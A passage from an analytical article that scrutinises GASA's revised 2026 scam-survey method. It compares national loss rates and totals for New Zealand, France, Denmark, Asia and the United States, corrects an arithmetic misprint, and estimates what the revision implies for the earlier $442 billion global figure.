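One reason GASA gives for the change is that some victims count fake investment profits as losses. The new steps leave this problem largely unsolved, because these victims will confirm the inflated sum twice. The steps also don't correct for misremembered dates or for adults who are offline.

The 2026 method can miss real victims. Only people who say they encountered a scam see the list of scam types, so someone who has forgotten a fake shop, or thinks of it as a bad purchase, doesn't see the list that might remind them. Experienced members of online panels may also say no because they have learned that a yes leads to more questions. The 2026 survey could therefore undercount victims somewhat, though the 2025 survey probably overcounted them.

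### A misprint in the French example

GASA illustrates the calculation with France, where 129 of 2,410 respondents had lost money, €1,573 on average. It scales this up to 2,901,896 adults, which is correct for an adult population of about 54 million. The last step contains an error:

2,901,896 × €1,573 = €4,564,682,408

GASA prints €4,654,687,678, which is €90 million more than the product, almost certainly because two digits were transposed. Swapping the first 6 and the 5 gives €4,564,687,678, which differs from the product by about €5,000, and rounding of the mean explains a difference that small.

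The misprint changes the total by 2%, far less than the uncertainty from having only 129 loss reports. GASA gives a range for New Zealand but not for France. If French losses are as unevenly distributed as New Zealand's, the 95% margin of error is about 41% either way, which gives a range of €2.7 billion to €6.4 billion.

### New Zealand, where the estimate fell by five sixths

The effect of the new method is easiest to see in New Zealand, because the inputs are public for both years. News Wire's *New Zealand scam losses put at $503.5 million by Netsafe* (2026), which the site says AI wrote, compares the two reports. Its figures for 2026 match those in Mitchell's *New Zealanders lose NZD $503.5 million to scams* (2026), and the multiplication is correct.

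| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents who lost money | 225 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,180 | |
| Loss rate | 22.5% | 7.6% | −66% |
| Mean loss | NZ$3,351.50 | NZ$1,623.40 | −52% |
| Adults affected | 904,621 | 310,126 | −66% |
| National total | NZ$3.03 billion | NZ$503.5 million | −83% |

If only the loss rate had changed, the total would have fallen to about NZ$1.03 billion. If only the mean had changed, it would have fallen to NZ$1.47 billion. Because the two multiply, the fairest way to divide the fall between them is by their logarithms:

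ln(7.6 ÷ 22.5) ≈ −1.08 and ln(1,623 ÷ 3,352) ≈ −0.72

The lower loss rate therefore accounts for about 60% of the fall and the lower mean for about 40%. Growth in the adult population had almost no effect.

The report gives a 95% range of NZ$255.7 million to NZ$751.2 million, or 49% either side of the estimate. The range is wide, but publishing it is an improvement, since GASA gave none for the $442 billion. Its width implies that the standard deviation of the losses is a little over twice their mean, close to the ratio assumed earlier for the American estimate.

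Chance can't explain the difference between the two years. Assuming the same spread of losses and 225 reports, the 2025 total would have a margin of error of about 31%. The lower end of its range would then be NZ$2.1 billion, nearly three times the upper end of the new range. Either losses collapsed within a year or the change of method produced most of the fall.

Bank records support the second explanation. According to Inside Government's *New report details NZ's $265 million fraud bill* (2025), 12 banks counted NZ$265 million in reported fraud over 12 months, of which about NZ$126 million came from scams in which the customer approved the payment. In GASA's *State of Scams in New Zealand 2025* (2025), 78% of the victims said they had told their bank or payment service. If their average loss was the same as that of the other victims, they would have reported about NZ$2.4 billion to these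 services, nine times what the banks recorded. Some victims paid through PayPal or a cryptocurrency exchange, and the survey and bank figures cover periods that only partly overlap, but neither fact comes close to explaining the difference.

The new estimate is still four times the banks' count of approved payments. Unreported losses and payments made outside the banks could plausibly account for the difference.

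The same surveys don't allow a reliable comparison of scam attempts between 2025 and 2026, because the questions changed. The share of New Zealanders who encountered a scam was 82% in 2025 and 83% in 2026, according to News Wire, but the average number of encounters per person fell from 152 to 88 a year.

### Other countries

Most of the new national totals have no published 2025 counterpart, but a few can be compared with figures from earlier editions.

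| Place | Loss rate in 2026 | Mean loss | New total | An earlier GASA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 7.6% | NZ$1,623 | NZ$503.5 million | NZ$3.03 billion (2025) |
| Denmark | – | – | 10.1 billion kroner | 6.9 billion kroner (2025) |
| France | 5.4% | €1,573 | €4.56 billion (corrected) | – |
| Spain | about 9% | €1,811 | €6.65 billion | – |
| Thailand | about 10% | 11,951 baht | 65.9 billion baht ($1.85 billion) | $17.2 billion (2024) |
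| Philippines | 15% | 10,427 pesos | 121.8 billion pesos | – |
| 13 Asian markets | 9% | – | $136.5 billion | $688 billion (2024) |

The rates for Spain and Thailand were calculated by dividing the total loss by the mean loss, then by the number of adults. The Thai amounts come from EconoTimes' *GASA Survey Estimates Thailand Scam Losses at About $1.85 Billion* (2026), and the Philippine amounts come from Nuval's *More Filipinos encounter scams in 2026* (2026).

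The Danish total rose by 46%, so the new method doesn't always produce a lower number. If Denmark's loss rate fell to the global average of 9%, its mean loss must have roughly quadrupled, to about 23,000 kroner. This could be because GASA stopped automatically trimming large losses. It is now stricter about who counts as a victim, but it keeps large losses if respondents confirm them. In a country with perhaps a hundred loss reports, two or three large losses that GASA would once have cut can raise the total by more than the stricter rules on victims reduce it. Danish losses may also have actually risen.

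GASA's new total for Asia is a fifth of the $688 billion it gave in 2024, after two changes of method. The new total is much closer to $114.1 billion, the top of the United Nations range for 2025, although that range covers a somewhat different set of countries. The $688 billion was six times the UN figure, and the choice of countries could not explain so large a difference.

Loss rates still vary widely between countries. GASA's Malaysian announcement reports a rate of 14%, and its *State of Scams in South Africa* (2026) reports 19%, compared with 5.4% in France. The South African rate is somewhat broader than the French one because it includes people who lost data.

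Newspapers have misreported some of these percentages because GASA calculates them from different groups. The Olive Press' *One in four Spaniards either lose money or give up personal data* (2026) takes its headline from a result that applies only to people who interacted with a scammer. Among all Spanish adults, about one in eleven lost money.

### The United States

GASA announced the American results in June without a dollar total. In the survey of 3,110 adults, 9% had lost money or personal data, down from the 22% who had lost money in the 2025 survey. The new rate is much closer to the 6% in Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), and part of the remaining difference may be because GASA also counted data losses.

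The total Americans lost depends on the average loss as well as the loss rate. Nine per cent of adults is about 24 million people. If they lost an average of $1,087, GASA's trimmed mean from 2025, the total would be $26 billion. With Gallup's mean of $4,371, it would be $105 billion.

The headline of GASA's *Scams Surge Across the U.S* (2026) states that "Engagement and Losses Continue to Rise", but the announcement gives no earlier figure for either. GASA's only comparable figure for losses, the loss rate, had fallen by more than half. GASA would have been wrong to present that as a decline in scams, because the method had changed, but it had even less reason to announce a rise.

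The same announcement contains a smaller error that could mislead anyone correcting complaint data for under-reporting. GASA writes that only 4% of victims report scams to the authorities, and then that 40% of those who lost money do. Since 9% of adults lost money, and 40% of 9% is 3.6%, the 4% must be a share of all adults. Dividing reported losses by 4% instead of 40% would make an estimate of total losses ten times too high.

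### The global report

The *Global State of Scams 2026*, by GASA and its partner Outseer, draws on a survey of 58,900 adults in 42 markets. According to GASA's summary, 35% of them had interacted with a scammer, 9% had lost money and 3% had reported a scam to the authorities. The summary doesn't give a dollar total to replace the $442 billion.

The sample was 28% larger than in 2025, but the loss rate was lower, so only about 5,300 people reported a loss, half as many as in 2025. That is an average of 126 per market, almost the same as in France. A typical national total therefore has a margin of error of around 40%, even if the sample represents the country perfectly. The stricter questions have probably made the estimates less biased, but they have also made them less precise.

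The new survey also covers more of 2025 than the survey behind the $442 billion estimate. In New Zealand, GASA surveyed people between 16 March and 13 April 2026, and its other reports use exchange rates from the same dates. If the fieldwork took place at the same time everywhere, about three quarters of the 12 months respondents were asked about fell in 2025. For the older survey, the share was less than a quarter.

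GASA gives two figures for the share of adults who encountered a scam. The headline of its press release puts it at "nearly two in three", which A24's *Küresel Dolandırıcılık Raporu*, a Turkish news report, gives as exactly 64%. GASA's summary of the report behind the press release puts it at 75%. One GASA web page shows both figures, one above the other, without explaining the difference.

The American and South African results suggest where the second figure comes from. In the United States, GASA reports that 82% encountered a scam and 43% interacted with a scammer, or 56% of those exposed. But those last two figures imply that 77% were exposed, not 82%. In South Africa, it reports that 85% encountered a scam and 54% interacted with a scammer, or 71% of those exposed, which implies that 76% were exposed. So GASA appears to use two measures of exposure, and to use the narrower one to calculate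 the share of exposed people who interacted with a scammer.

The order of the questions is a likely reason for the difference. Respondents first say whether they encountered any scam, and then choose types from a list. Some may say yes but find no type that fits, in which case 75% would be the share who said yes and 64% the share who also named a type. GASA may instead have weighted only one of the figures by population, which would give more influence to large countries with low exposure. But there are also gaps within single countries, which weighting between countries can't produce, so the first explanation is more likely. The difference doesn't affect the figure of 9% for people who lost money.

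### No result on AI

None of the results that GASA has announced from the 2026 surveys concerns AI. Its description of the method includes steps for establishing the kind of scam, whether the respondent interacted with it and how much money they lost, but none for finding out how the scammer worked. The full questionnaires may include a question about AI, but they are in the appendices of the reports, most of which GASA provides only to members or to readers who register.

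News coverage nevertheless mentioned AI alongside the new numbers. In November, during GASA's summit in Bangkok, CNA's *Scam losses across Asia estimated at US$136.5b in past year* (2026) included in its headline a warning from experts about a growing AI threat. Although the $136.5 billion came from the survey rather than from those experts, a reader could easily take it as a measure of the AI threat, as with the $442 billion.

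The stricter method could make a question about AI more useful than it was in 2024, when GASA asked whether people thought AI had played a part in an *attempt* to scam them. GASA now identifies people who lost money and has them confirm the amount, so it could ask these victims whether they noticed AI and compare the losses of those who did with the losses of those who didn't. Their answers would still miss AI that they couldn't detect. If AI's share were 12%, as in Gallup's survey, the roughly 5,300 loss reports worldwide would include about 640 AI cases, enough for a rough global comparison but only about 15 per country.

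### Why the lower rate doesn't show a decline

Other records show no drop like the one from 23% to 9%. A real fall of that size would be extraordinary, because it would mean about 60% fewer victims within about a year, across dozens of countries with different laws, banks and telephone networks.

In the United Kingdom, losses to payment fraud rose by 8% in the first half of 2026, to £659.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Losses from transfers that criminals tricked customers into making, the type of fraud that most resembles scams, rose by 22% to £316 million. In Australia, the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down* (2026) puts the losses reported to Scamwatch in the first three months of 2026 at A$76.7 million, 17% less than a year earlier. Losses reported to police also fell. The British and Australian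 changes go in opposite directions, and both are small compared with a 61% drop in the loss rate.

GASA also changed its question about encounters with scams. In 2025 it asked how often, if ever, people were exposed to attempts to scam them, and in 2026 whether they had encountered a scam in the past 12 months. The share of adults who encountered a scam went from 72% to 79% in Thailand and from 77% to 84% in the Philippines, and The Olive Press took a similar increase in Spain as proof that fraud was growing there. But the new wording could easily account for a difference of a few points. If the change of method means that the lower loss rate can't be read as a decline, it also weakens the evidence that scam encounters increased.

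GASA could have measured the effect of the new questions by giving half of the 2026 respondents the old questionnaire. The difference between the halves would have shown how much of the fall came from the method, and any remaining change could have been a real trend. GASA's account of the new method doesn't mention such a test, so the 2026 survey starts a new series. The first meaningful comparison will be with 2027, if GASA keeps the questions the same.

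### What the revision implies for the $442 billion

Applying the new loss rate to the old estimate and leaving everything else unchanged gives

$442 billion × 9 ÷ 23 ≈ $173 billion

This is too simple to serve as a new total. The people excluded by the stricter questions may have reported smaller losses than the rest, so excluding them may have raised the mean loss. Ending the trimming would raise it further, as it may have done in Denmark. In New Zealand, however, the mean fell by half.

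The totals already published are a better guide. Those for the 13 Asian markets, France, Spain, Denmark and New Zealand add up to about $151 billion. GASA's announcement has no figure for the United States, but adding Gallup's $68 billion brings the sum to about $219 billion. If all the Asian markets are among the 42, this sum leaves out 24 others, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Brazil and Nigeria.

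The total would reach $442 billion only if these 24 markets had lost about $223 billion. That is well over one and a half times the Asian total, though they have roughly a third as many adults. Some of them are much richer than India or Indonesia, so a large sum is possible. But at the French average of about $97 per adult, they would have lost around $95 billion, and many of them are poorer than France. The 2026 results suggest a total nearer $300 billion than $442 billion, with a margin of error that could easily be $100 billion.

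This agrees with the earlier evidence that GASA had counted too many victims, especially in Kenya and Nigeria. It also makes a return to the trillion-dollar estimates very unlikely. The $442 billion estimate is still used, including in GASA's 2026 policy agenda, which cites it together with the 23% loss rate.
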